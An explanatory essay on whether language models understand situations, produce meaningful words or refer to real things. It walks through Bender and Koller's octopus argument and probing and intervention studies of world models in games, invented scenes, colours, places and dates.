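# What World Models Inside Language Models Show About Understanding, Meaning and Reference

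## What are the three claims, and why are they confused?

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) examined the internal states of two early models as they processed descriptions of very simple scenes, including rooms in a text adventure game. Suppose a description puts only a key in a chest, and the next sentence is "You pick up the key". The chest is now empty, although this is never stated. The researchers found that a simple classifier could often read this kind of unstated information from the models' internal states.

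Later studies reported internal states that track the pieces in a board game or the locations of real landmarks. The term *world-model finding* covers these results and any other experimental evidence that a model carries in its internal states, and perhaps uses, information about the state or structure of a domain that its text describes. People disagree about what these findings show, partly because they use them as evidence about three different claims.

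The *situation claim* is that a model understands the situations its text describes. In the chest example, the model would understand the state of the room after the key has gone.

The *meaning claim* is that the words a model produces or processes have meaning, whether or not they refer to anything. If a model writes "the chest is empty", the claim is that these words are a meaningful English sentence rather than marks that happen to look like one.

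The *reference claim* is that a model's words pick out actual objects, places, people or kinds. If a chatbot writes "Paris lies on the Seine", the claim is that "Paris" picks out the city itself. The chest cannot serve as an example, because a game program generated the room and no such chest exists.

### How a language model works

Text enters a model as *tokens*, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and turns into the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model maps each number to a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from the surrounding text into every vector. The vector for "bat" may begin with features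 of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token.

During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers used in its calculations, to make that token more probable. When the training data is only text, the model is never shown a chest. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) divides the making of a chatbot into two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token across a body of text that often contains trillions of words. It can then continue text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. *Posttraining* adapts the model with sample conversations and with answers that people have ranked for qualities such as helpfulness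 and honesty. Many recent models also take images or sound as input, but the philosophical dispute has mostly concerned what a model can get from text.

The weights stay fixed once training ends, so any information about this particular chest and key must be in the *activations*, the values that the network computes for a particular input. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes a layer's activations at one moment as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit in the layer. Researchers can check whether points for similar inputs lie close together, or whether some direction in the space corresponds to a feature of what the text describes. They train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to read a chosen feature from the activations. They also use *interventions*, in which they change the activations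 and check whether the output changes as expected.

Evidence about a model can come from its architecture, training data and objective, or from examining what the trained network has learned. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy", the inference that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing except predict tokens. World-model findings come from examining trained networks, while the most influential argument against meaning in language models reasons from the training data.

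### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), make that argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages over an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

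The octopus handles small talk well. A then sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks B for suggestions. The octopus has never come across a coconut or a rope, so it answers "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that sort of thing. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. The octopus can't help her, but the bear eats A before she can notice the deception.

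Bender and Koller's definitions are more exact than the story. They define *form* as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. *Meaning* relates form to something outside language. They write it as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that someone can use *e* to evoke. For example, the intent behind "Open the window!" concerns a window in the room that speaker and listener share. To *understand* an expression is to retrieve *i* given *e*.

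A further relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning *s*, which stays constant across all its uses. Bender and Koller leave open what conventional meanings are, but require that one can interpret them, for instance by checking whether they are true in a model of the world. A listener uses knowledge of the language to get from the words to *s*, then guesses the speaker's intent *i*.

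Bender and Koller argue that a model trained only on text receives expressions without their intents or conventional meanings, so it has no signal from which to learn M or C. In their view, more text does not help, because it only adds more form. They compare this to training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without ever showing it a program running, and then asking it to execute one. They call the test ridiculous and say this is their point, since the training data lack what the test requires.

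Bender and Koller's prediction that the octopus must give itself away now looks weak. When they gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, an early model, in 2019, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" But Coelho Mollo and Millière observe in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that current models often reply plausibly to questions like the one about the catapult, and they retell the story so that the castaways may never notice the switch. Bender and Koller's verdict on the octopus does not depend on their prediction. They say A might well accept "Cool idea, great job!" as a meaningful reply, but only because A supplies all of its meaning.

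The argument applies only to language models as the paper defines them, which are systems trained only to predict strings. The paper allows that richer training signals might teach some aspects of meaning. A chatbot posttrained on human judgements falls outside the definition, so the argument doesn't settle whether it has learned any meaning.

### Cases that separate the claims

When one person tells another that the kettle is boiling, the speaker understands the situation, the words have meaning, and "the kettle" refers to a kettle. These three occur together so often in human conversation that people naturally treat evidence for one as evidence for the others, but they don't always occur together, even in ordinary cases.

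A printed page can refer to things without understanding anything. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give the example of a biographer who writes the name "Shakespeare". The name refers to the poet, and so does the same name in a printed copy of the biography. It would still refer to him in a photocopy made by accident, even though the photocopier understands nothing about him.

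Some phrases have a meaning but no referent. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, give the example of "perpetual motion machine". No such machine can exist, yet people understand the phrase well enough to explain why. "King of San Francisco" refers to nobody, but one can still reason that such a king would live in the Presidio. Other expressions are not the kind that refer. Lederman and Mahowald, for example, count "was born" as meaningful but reserve reference for nouns and names.

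Following a situation does not require real objects either. A listener who hears a story in which Anna hides a letter in the piano and her brother then sells the piano knows that the letter has left the house, even though Anna, the letter and the piano never existed. The key and the chest are made up too, so tracking them perfectly would not show that a model's words refer to anything real.

The claims are not wholly independent. Lederman and Mahowald stipulate that any expression that refers has a meaning, and that many meaningful expressions do not refer. On this usage, if a model's words refer, they also have meaning, but evidence that they have meaning does not settle whether they refer. The stipulation is fairly harmless, because even a philosopher who thinks that a name contributes nothing except its bearer can accept it by treating the bearer as the name's meaning.

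The relation between the situation claim and the meaning claim is less clear. By Bender and Koller's definition, a model could track the chest perfectly and still mean nothing by its reply if it had no message to convey. They also use "understanding" to mean recovering what a speaker wants to get across, which is different from tracking a situation. For example, a person can follow every event in a story but miss that the teller is being ironic.

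### Three things that can have a meaning

Part of the trouble lies in the word "meaning" itself, which applies to at least three sorts of thing.

One claim is about the public meaning of a word. "Chest" has a meaning in English that dictionaries record and that doesn't depend on who prints it. Bender and Koller call this the conventional meaning and write it as *s*.

Another kind of meaning is the message a speaker intends on a particular occasion. Bender and Koller borrow an example from the psychologist Herbert Clark, in which a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon". The photographer wants them to pose with a hand tucked inside their coat. A dictionary entry for "Napoleon" need not mention this pose, so the listener has to work out what the photographer means.

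The last is an internal state. A pattern of activity in a brain or a network might be about something, such as a chest being empty, without being a word or a message to anybody. Philosophers usually call what such a state is about its *content*. In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière list mental content, speaker meaning and conventional meaning among the things people call "meaning", and count this ambiguity as one source of confusion in the debate.

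Different evidence bears on each claim. Finding out what a public word means requires studying the community that uses it, while finding out what a speaker meant requires some idea of the speaker's intentions. Probes and interventions examine a model's internal states, so world-model findings are directly evidence about the content of those states. Drawing conclusions about the meaning of the model's words takes a further argument. Coelho Mollo and Millière offer one, arguing that if internal states with content help to cause a model's output, the output gets its meaning from those states and does not depend on a human reader for it. Bender and Koller had considered whether neural representations could be meanings and rejected the idea, because they thought such representations lack the interpretations that conventional meanings need. They also denied that these representations are communicative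 intents, because they are not sufficient for building a coconut catapult correctly.

Williams asks whether models have internal representations of the real world. He notes that Bender and Koller, strictly speaking, ask instead whether models understand expressions of a language, but he thinks their octopus thought experiment raises a parallel difficulty for his own question.

### Where the claims run together

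Bender and Koller respond to publications that describe models as "understanding" language or capturing "meaning". They argue that a system trained only on form has "a priori no way to ...". In their octopus thought experiment, they move between claims about reference, meaning and understanding. They say that the octopus could not "pick out the referent of a word", that it "did not learn meaning", and that if A accepts its reply, this is not because the octopus "understood the meaning of A's instructions".

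These shifts follow from the definitions, in which understanding is recovering an intent and intents are about things outside language. A reader who accepts those definitions can move from one notion to the next, but one who takes "understanding" to mean keeping track of a situation, or "meaning" to be what a dictionary records, needs a further argument.

Critics have tended to answer an argument somewhat different from Bender and Koller's. Piantadosi and Hill read the octopus test as assuming that reference determines meaning, and they offer "justice" and the perpetual motion machine as counterexamples. But Bender and Koller define meaning through communicative intents, which they say can concern bank accounts or a purely hypothetical world, so a phrase without a referent is no counterexample to their definition. Piantadosi and Hill discuss communicative intentions separately, as "separable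 from meaning and reference", but Bender and Koller's definition doesn't allow intentions to be separated from meaning. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) also presents the octopus as a case of missing reference. Its answer depends on whether meaning is reference alone or includes what the logician Gottlob Frege called *sense*, roughly the way an expression presents its object. For example, "morning star" and "evening star" present the planet Venus in two ways. Bender and Koller do invite the reading based on reference, since they say the octopus fails because it doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to.

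Li and colleagues offer their experiments as a response to arguments like Bender and Koller's. They ask whether models "represent and reason about the world they describe", and conclude that training on text appears to produce "models of meaning". Their reason for moving from situations to meaning comes from dynamic semantics, a family of linguistic theories in which a sentence's meaning is the change it makes to the set of situations that remain possible. For example, "The only thing in the chest is an old key" rules out every situation with an apple in the chest. An internal state that changes in step with this set meets some of the theory's requirements for a meaning.

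Li and colleagues say the phrase holds only in a "narrow sense". They compare the states they found, which they call approximate and error-prone, to the simplest components of the linguistic theories. Their scenes contain a handful of objects, and they acknowledge that the coconut catapult belongs to a far richer world. The paper's title does not include these qualifications. The experiments also do not test for communicative intent, so Bender and Koller could accept every measurement and keep their conclusion.

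Those who argue that models can refer also confuse two questions. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that models may refer by belonging to a human speech community. Lederman and Mahowald object that Mandelkern and Linzen often switch, without saying so, between asking whether an *agent* refers and asking whether an *inscription* does. The difference matters because the name on the photocopied page refers to someone, even though the photocopier is not an agent referring to anyone.

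Researchers still mix these claims together. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) reports that researchers commonly use "understanding" for a model's capacity to encode the meaning of language. It connects this usage with the field's practice of judging systems by whether they perform tasks that people believe require understanding. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) lists "meaning, understanding, or reference" together as things that a purely mechanical description of a model seems to rule out. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) begins its conclusion with the idea that language is meaningful because it is about the world. It then doubts that words are meaningful *to* a model, but finally allows that models can "understand" language abstractly.

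*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that about half of the language-technology researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Because "understand" is ambiguous, two respondents could have agreed on every fact about the models and still given opposite answers.

Coelho Mollo and Millière separate the claims more strictly than most. They argue that the internal states and outputs of some models can connect with the world, partly because of how developers train them, but they say they do not address whether models understand language or anything else. They call running these questions together "a conflation we strive to avoid". They add that grounded states may be a step towards understanding but are unlikely to be enough for it. Under their 2026 post, a reader, Wolfgang Stegemann, still objected that a thermometer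 correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that machines do not understand meaning however elaborate their causal connections. His point about understanding denies something they had not claimed, but he also holds that no causal relation could amount to meaning, which does engage with their view.

A stronger objection is that the distinction, even if real, may not be useful. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what connecting a model's words with the world achieves if it doesn't count as evidence of understanding. One result is that the words can be wrong about something in particular. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a crude program that swaps names in existing sentences and prints "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The program understands nothing, yet the sentence is false because of a fact about Obama. If the name referred to nobody, the sentence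 could not be wrong about him.

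## What have researchers found inside language models?

Most world-model findings come from probes, interventions, or both. Some concern invented worlds, like the room with the chest, where a person or a program made up the objects. Others concern formal worlds, like a board game, where rules fix every possible state. Others concern facts about the actual world, such as the colours people see, the positions of cities, and the years when things happened.

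### How probing and intervention work

A probing experiment starts with labeled texts. To test whether a model's activations encode what a chest contains, for example, researchers need many texts about chests, each labeled with what the chest contains at the end of the text. They run the texts through the model and save the activations at a chosen layer and word, such as the last mention of "chest". They then train a probe to predict the label from the activations, and test it on texts not used in training.

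The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies the activation vector *x* by a matrix *W* to get a score for each possible answer, then uses the softmax function to turn the scores into probabilities that add up to one: *p*(*x*) = softmax(*Wx*). Each answer has its own direction in the space of activations, and the probe picks the answer whose direction best matches the vector. Researchers like linear probes because they do little computation of their own. Suppose the activations record only that a key was in the chest and that the player picked up a key. A large probe might learn to infer from this that the chest is empty, so its success would not show that the model had computed that fact.

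Probes can also do well for uninteresting reasons. If most chests in a game end up empty, a probe that always answers "empty" will usually be right. Researchers compare a probe with baselines, such as guessing the most frequent answer or training the same probe on a network with random weights. A random network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the words it receives, so a probe can often extract some information from them. In another check, called a control task, researchers shuffle the labels to measure how much the probe can memorise.

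A network can contain information that does not affect its output, so researchers use interventions to test whether it does. Partway through a run, they may add a vector to the activations, hold one unit at a chosen value, or copy in activations from a run on a different text, which they call patching. Beforehand, they work out which output would be correct if the state represented by the altered activations were the real one. If the output shifts towards that answer only when they alter the activations, those activations help to cause the output.

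### Beakers, rooms and boxes

Li and colleagues, who gave the example of the chest and the key, probed two models, BART and T5, in two invented domains. In Alchemy, each text lists the amount and colour of liquid in several beakers, then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix the contents. TextWorld generates simple adventure games, and each text records a player's actions and the game's responses. The researchers first fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on text from these domains, then froze the models' weights and trained the probes.

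The probes had to recover the set of situations that the text leaves open, which dynamic semantics calls an *information state*. A proposition such as "the chest contains the key" is true in an information state if it holds in all of these situations, false if it holds in none, and unknown otherwise. In Alchemy only one situation is possible, because the text gives the starting contents and every instruction has a definite result. In TextWorld some things stay unknown, because a player who has not explored enough may be unable to tell, for example, whether an old key fits a door.

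Li and colleagues scored the probes in two ways. An entity, such as a beaker, counted as correct only if the probe labelled every proposition about it correctly. A whole state counted as correct only if the probe made no mistakes. The table gives the results for T5, with the baselines below them.

| Source of the prediction | Alchemy, entities | Alchemy, whole states | TextWorld, entities | TextWorld, whole states |
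|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, pretrained and fine-tuned | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| T5, pretrained only | 74.1% | 4.3% | 94.3% | 38.9% |
| Untrained network | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Assuming nothing changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Guessing the most frequent final state | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

The scores for entities are less impressive than they look. In TextWorld, guessing without looking at the activations would get 81.8% of entities right. In Alchemy, the trained model beats an untrained one by only about ten points. The scores for whole states separate the trained model from these baselines much better, since lucky guesses about single objects rarely add up to a completely correct state. Even so, the probe failed to recover nearly half the TextWorld states and about six in seven of the Alchemy states, in tasks that Li and colleagues say most people would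 find very simple.

Most of what the probes found came from general pretraining. They did nearly as well on entities when T5 had no fine-tuning, but with a network trained only on the domain texts, they got 62.8% of entities right in Alchemy and 81.2% in TextWorld. The information was also partly tied to particular words. In Alchemy, probes read a beaker's final state best from the opening description of that beaker, and barely beat guessing when they used another beaker's description. In TextWorld, reading an object's state from the words for a different object lowered accuracy by only one to three points.

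For the intervention, Li and colleagues wrote pairs of texts with the same opening description. One text ended by draining the first beaker, and the other by draining the second. They took the activations from the first text and replaced those for the second beaker's description with the matching ones from the other text, creating a mixture that no actual text had produced. If the activations carry the state of each beaker, the model should then continue as though both were empty, and should not suggest pouring from either. With the mixture, 75.4% of T5's continuations were consistent with both beakers being empty, compared with 37.9% for the first text's unaltered activations and 29.1% for the second's. For BART, the figure was 57.7% with the mixture, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%. The activations therefore affect what the model writes next, but the experiment does not show whether the models'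 ordinary mistakes come from errors in these states.

This result depends partly on how BART and T5 are built. Both read the entire text before they write anything, so the activations for an opening description can reflect what happens at the end. Most current chatbots process text from left to right, so their activations for a word cannot reflect anything that comes later. Such a model might update a record of the whole scene after every sentence, or it might work out the state of the scene only when it has to produce an answer.

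Larger models have become better at giving the right answer. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) compared models on three tasks that require keeping track of changes. GPT-4 and Llama 3 could track the changes, especially when they wrote out intermediate steps. Models from the previous generation handled the early steps but often failed after a certain number of them. Such tests measure only the answers, but two experiments from 2026 looked at how models reach them.

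Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used texts about seven boxes. Each text gives the contents of the boxes, describes objects being put in, removed or moved, and breaks off at a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". The researchers trained probes on the model's activations at that last word. "Global" probes predicted which box held each object, while "local" probes predicted only whether an object was in the box named at the end. In CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion weights, the local probes reached an accuracy near 0.9, compared with about 0.5 by chance. The global probes stayed below 0.3 for objects mentioned in the text, compared with about 0.12 by chance. Other probes easily identified which objects the text had mentioned. So the model represented the contents of the named box and which objects had been mentioned, but only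 weakly represented where every object was.

Tang and colleagues also looked for updated states in the phrases that describe each change, and for signs that the model works through the changes in order from one layer to the next, but found neither. The model seems to gather all the relevant changes at once, at the end. It handles removal with a tag that suppresses the removed object as an answer. Because this tag is global, it can cause mistakes. The researchers used it to predict errors, which they then confirmed in the models' behaviour, and they corrected some of these errors by cancelling the tag.

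Other researchers had trained small models specifically to track changes, and those models did combine the changes layer by layer. Tang and colleagues suspect that this was less necessary for their own models because the texts name every object, so a model can look up the name.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, reached a similar conclusion through interventions. In their example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The text then swaps the contents of R and S, and the model is asked what R contains. The model could update its record right after the swap, so that R is paired with the sock, or it could keep the original pairs and apply the swap only when it is asked the question. With the second method, if each pair has a number and boxes *i* and *j* have swapped contents, the model would answer a question about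 one box by replacing *i* with *j*, or *j* with *i*, leaving any other number unchanged, and fetching the object stored under the resulting number.

Oh and Demberg patched activations between runs on texts that differed in one box or object. Information about the sock travelled directly from its first mention in the text to the answer, without passing through an updated record of Box R. Information about the boxes had its main effects after the swap and on the way to the answer. These results fit the second possibility. In Gemma-2-9B, one of the four models they tested, 38 of the 672 attention heads (the units that carry out attention) were enough to reach an accuracy of 0.89. The full model scored 1.00, and random sets of 38 heads averaged 0.34.

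They also tested what some of these heads do by copying only the heads' attention patterns, which determine the words they draw on, from a second text into the model's run on the original. When the second text's correct answer was in a different position, the model's score for "rabbit", the word in that position in the original text, rose by 6.79. In a control where the second text differed only in its objects, the score for that text's answer, "egg", rose by only 0.26. These heads apparently select a position and do not carry the object itself.

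The 2026 results are compatible with the experiments on beakers. Li and colleagues used models that can look ahead in the text, and read each object's state separately, from words about that object. Tang and colleagues searched for a single place that holds the whole scene. The 2026 results count against the idea that a left-to-right model keeps a full picture of everything it has read and updates it as it reads, at least in these tasks. The largest model in either study was Llama-3.1-70B, from 2024, and neither study looked inside the most capable systems of 2026.

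### Othello, chess and street maps

Board games make probing easier because researchers know the exact state of the board after every move. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of Othello games. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A transcript is a list of squares, such as C5 and D6, and the network's vocabulary consists of the 60 squares where a disc can be played. The network never receives the rules or a picture of the board.

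After the network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games could not explain this, because when the researchers removed every game that opened with C5 from the training data, about a quarter of all possible games, the error rate on the missing games was only 0.02%.

A simple program can compute the state of the board from the list of moves alone, and the probes tested whether the network computes it too. Linear probes for whether a square was black, white or empty did poorly, with error rates of at least 20.4%, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes had error rates as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

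Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the earlier linear probes had been trained to detect the wrong feature. The network sorts discs by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than by whether they are black or white, so a black disc changes category every turn. Linear probes trained on "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy.

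Both teams then changed the network's internal representation of the board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues picked one square and adjusted the activations, layer after layer, until the probe indicated a disc of the other colour. They then compared the network's most probable moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missed legal move and each included illegal move as an error. The change reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. For boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

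Nanda and colleagues needed only one addition per layer, *x*′ = *x* + *αv*, where *v* is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" and *α* sets the size of the change. This brought the errors down to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner and 0.02 when they erased a disc. These are among the clearest results in the field, since the network's predictions match the altered board almost perfectly even though the list of moves has not changed.

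In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, which they trained on Othello. They report that an unsupervised method matched the models' features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, and that different models learned strongly similar features.

Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer of Othello-GPT than the complete board. They had expected the network to compute the board first and then the legal moves. They suggest that it may have a simpler way to find legal moves late in the game, when few squares are empty. It still used the board in late positions, because changing its internal representation of the board continued to change its moves.

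Researchers who examined the Othello network in 2024 found many rules tied to particular squares. Roughly, one neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The neuron does not apply this rule to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It also responds wrongly when B4 or C4 belongs to the current player, and later layers have to correct the result. Other neurons detect patterns of discs that make a certain move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and single neurons in three of the network's layers recognised about three quarters of them almost without error. The researchers' best guess was that the network uses a large collection of separate rules of thumb, but they couldn't rule out that it has also learned a compact general method.

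This evidence does not settle whether a network's picture of the game is coherent, because the network could assemble a consistent board from many local rules. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces tests of coherence that use only a model's predictions. The paper first shows why counting legal moves is not enough. In a version of Connect-4 where each of the seven columns holds 1,000 discs and the game continues until the board is full, a program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, would make legal moves in more than 99% of positions.

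Their tests compare longer continuations. *Compression precision* measures how often a model allows the same continuations after two sequences of moves that lead to the same position, as it should. If two sequences lead to different positions, some continuation must be legal after only one of them. *Distinction recall* is the share of such continuations that the model identifies, and *distinction precision* is the share of the differences it identifies that are real. A perfect model scores 1.00 on all three.

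Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to networks trained on Othello games and on routes through Manhattan, and to general language models solving seating puzzles. They did not measure distinction precision for the puzzles.

| Model and training data | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello-GPT, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
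| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4, seating puzzles | 0.21 | not measured | 0.56 |

The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games, which uses the many local rules, passes the test almost perfectly, so those rules together yield a coherent game. The version trained on championship games fails, even though its top-ranked move is legal about 95% of the time. Experts rarely make bad moves, so training on their games does little to teach a network to distinguish illegal moves from poor ones.

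Although Manhattan is a real place, the networks received only numbered start and end points and directions such as "east" and "north", so their data described a formal system much like a game. Nearly all their turns were legal, and probes could read the current intersection with at least 91% accuracy. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by the routes of the network trained on random walks, and it contained streets with impossible directions and others that would have to pass over their neighbours. A correct map with the same rate of random errors added looked much closer to the real one, so occasional errors could not explain the impossible streets.

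The problem showed up in practice when the researchers forced detours. At each turn, with a probability of 10%, they replaced the shortest-route network's choice with the legal turn it rated least likely. The network then completed only 6% of its routes. The network trained on random walks did much better, completing 74% even when the researchers replaced three quarters of its turns with random legal ones.

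GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle when the clues fixed all three seats. But it often accepted a further statement after one set of clues and rejected it after another, although both sets left the same arrangements possible. The researchers could test GPT-4 only by asking it questions, so they measured the consistency of its answers, not its internal states.

More recent work on chess has been less encouraging than the Othello experiments. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 networks on either random games or games played by humans and computers. They call a network *sound* if its chosen move is legal after every possible legal sequence of moves. They looked for failures using an opponent that chose legal moves to make an illegal reply as likely as possible.

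None of the 24 networks was sound. The networks with the most training data gave legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary test games. But the opponent forced an illegal move in 97% of games against one of them, which was trained by next-token prediction on 10 million random games. Against a network trained on 16 million human games, the opponent succeeded a little under 40% of the time from familiar openings and 86% of the time after 60 random opening moves. Many networks also became unreliable as soon as a chess game ran longer than any in their training data.

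Balogh and Jelasity then asked whether the networks use the board that a probe can read. They calculated the direction in which the activations would have to change to improve the board reading, and the direction that would improve the move prediction. The two were almost at right angles. Training a network to report the board as well as the next move hardly improved its play. They also tested the network trained on human games against an opponent that tried to confuse the probe. In about four in five cases where the network made an illegal move, the move was illegal on the board that the probe read.

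They conclude that the board readings have no causal role in most of their networks. That goes further than their evidence, because their probes read only the last layer, while the Othello interventions also changed earlier ones. A network might use the board in its middle layers and keep a copy at the end that no longer affects the move. Still, the results show that a probe can accurately read information that does not drive the output, and that the close link found in Othello may not hold in other games.

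### Colours, places and dates

For real-world domains, researchers compare a model's activations with measurements of those domains. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, asked whether models trained on text arrange colour words the way people see colours. They used CIELAB, a standard three-dimensional colour space in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. They placed 18 common colour words in this space using an earlier survey in which 51 people had named 330 colour samples.

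They first tested whether the model's activations are more similar for colours that look more alike. Orange looks more like red than like blue, for example, so the activations for "orange" should be closer to those for "red". The researchers measured the agreement across all pairs of colour words with a rank correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical order. In BERT, an early language model, the best layer reached 0.26 when the words appeared in ordinary sentences. This correlation is modest but unlikely to be due to chance, and it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours.

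Their other method trained a linear map from activations to positions in the colour space. They scored the map by how much more of the variation in colour it explained with the real colours than with shuffled ones. BERT's best score was 0.76. Simple counts of which words occur near each colour word scored between 0.70 and 0.72, which means that much of the structure is available from word statistics without a large model. The study included no intervention, so it does not show whether the models use this arrangement when they write about colour.

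Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested how language models learn from examples in the prompt. According to Vafa and colleagues and to Li, Hopkins and colleagues, Patel and Pavlick found that the models could map words for directions and colours onto a structured domain, and that larger models could apply directions to new grid layouts.

The best-known study of real places is *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023). They collected the names of 39,585 places around the world, and separate sets of places in the United States and New York City. They also collected three sets of dated items, which were historical figures with their death years, songs, films and books with their release dates, and news headlines with their publication dates. They ran each name or headline through the Llama-2 models and trained linear probes on the activations at its last token to predict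 the latitude and longitude or the date.

For the largest model, with 70 billion weights, the probes explained 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world and 86% for the United States, but only 36% for New York City, perhaps because many of the schools, bridges and public buildings on the list are obscure. The probes explained 84% of the variation for historical figures, 89% for works of entertainment and 75% for headlines. Larger models did better than smaller ones, and nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones.

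Such a probe might learn geography that the model lacks. Suppose the activations record only which country a place is in. A probe trained on coordinates could learn where each country lies and put every city at its country's centre, which would look like a decent world map. To check, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the training data and tested the probe on places there. For each place, they measured the error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. A perfect probe would score 0 and a random one 0.5. For the largest model, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others, but at the wrong position. In New York City, leaving out a borough raised the error from 0.262 to 0.433, not far from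 chance.

Gurnee and Tegmark call the results on missing countries weak evidence that the models have learned spatial features of their own, which the probe converts to latitude and longitude. They acknowledge that a set of overlapping regions, larger or smaller than countries, could produce the same pattern. Word statistics also contain some geographic information, and earlier researchers had used the words that appear near city names in text to recover rough positions for a few hundred well-known cities. Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh reported in 2012 that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of the fictional Middle-earth.

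To find out whether the models use this information, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons that line up with the probes' directions. They found some that respond to where a place is and others that respond to when something happened. In the smallest Llama-2 model, they took a neuron whose activity correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model sentences stating that a famous work "was written in 19" and held the neuron at different values while the model predicted the next digits. Changing the neuron's value could change the predicted decade in all three examples, which were a song, a film and a book.

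## When does an internal state represent the world and not only the text?

If a probe can read a chest's contents from a model's activations, the activations must contain that information. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, points out that it is less obvious what else a successful probe shows. Machine-learning researchers often call any internal activation a "representation". Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more strictly, for states that help explain why a system succeeds or fails. In this sense, a *representation* is an internal state that carries information about something, that the system uses because it carries this information, and that can be wrong.

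Many things carry information. Smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer carries information about temperature (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*). As the philosopher Fred Dretske defines information, a state can carry the information that there is a fire only if there is one. Such information is never false, so a theory of representation needs another way to explain how a state can be wrong.

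### Tests for information and use

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turns these requirements into experiments. She divides a network at some layer. The layers below it turn a text *s* into an activation vector *h*(*s*), and the layers above it turn that vector into an output. She also chooses a task, a measure of how good each output is, and a property *Z* of the texts, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural.

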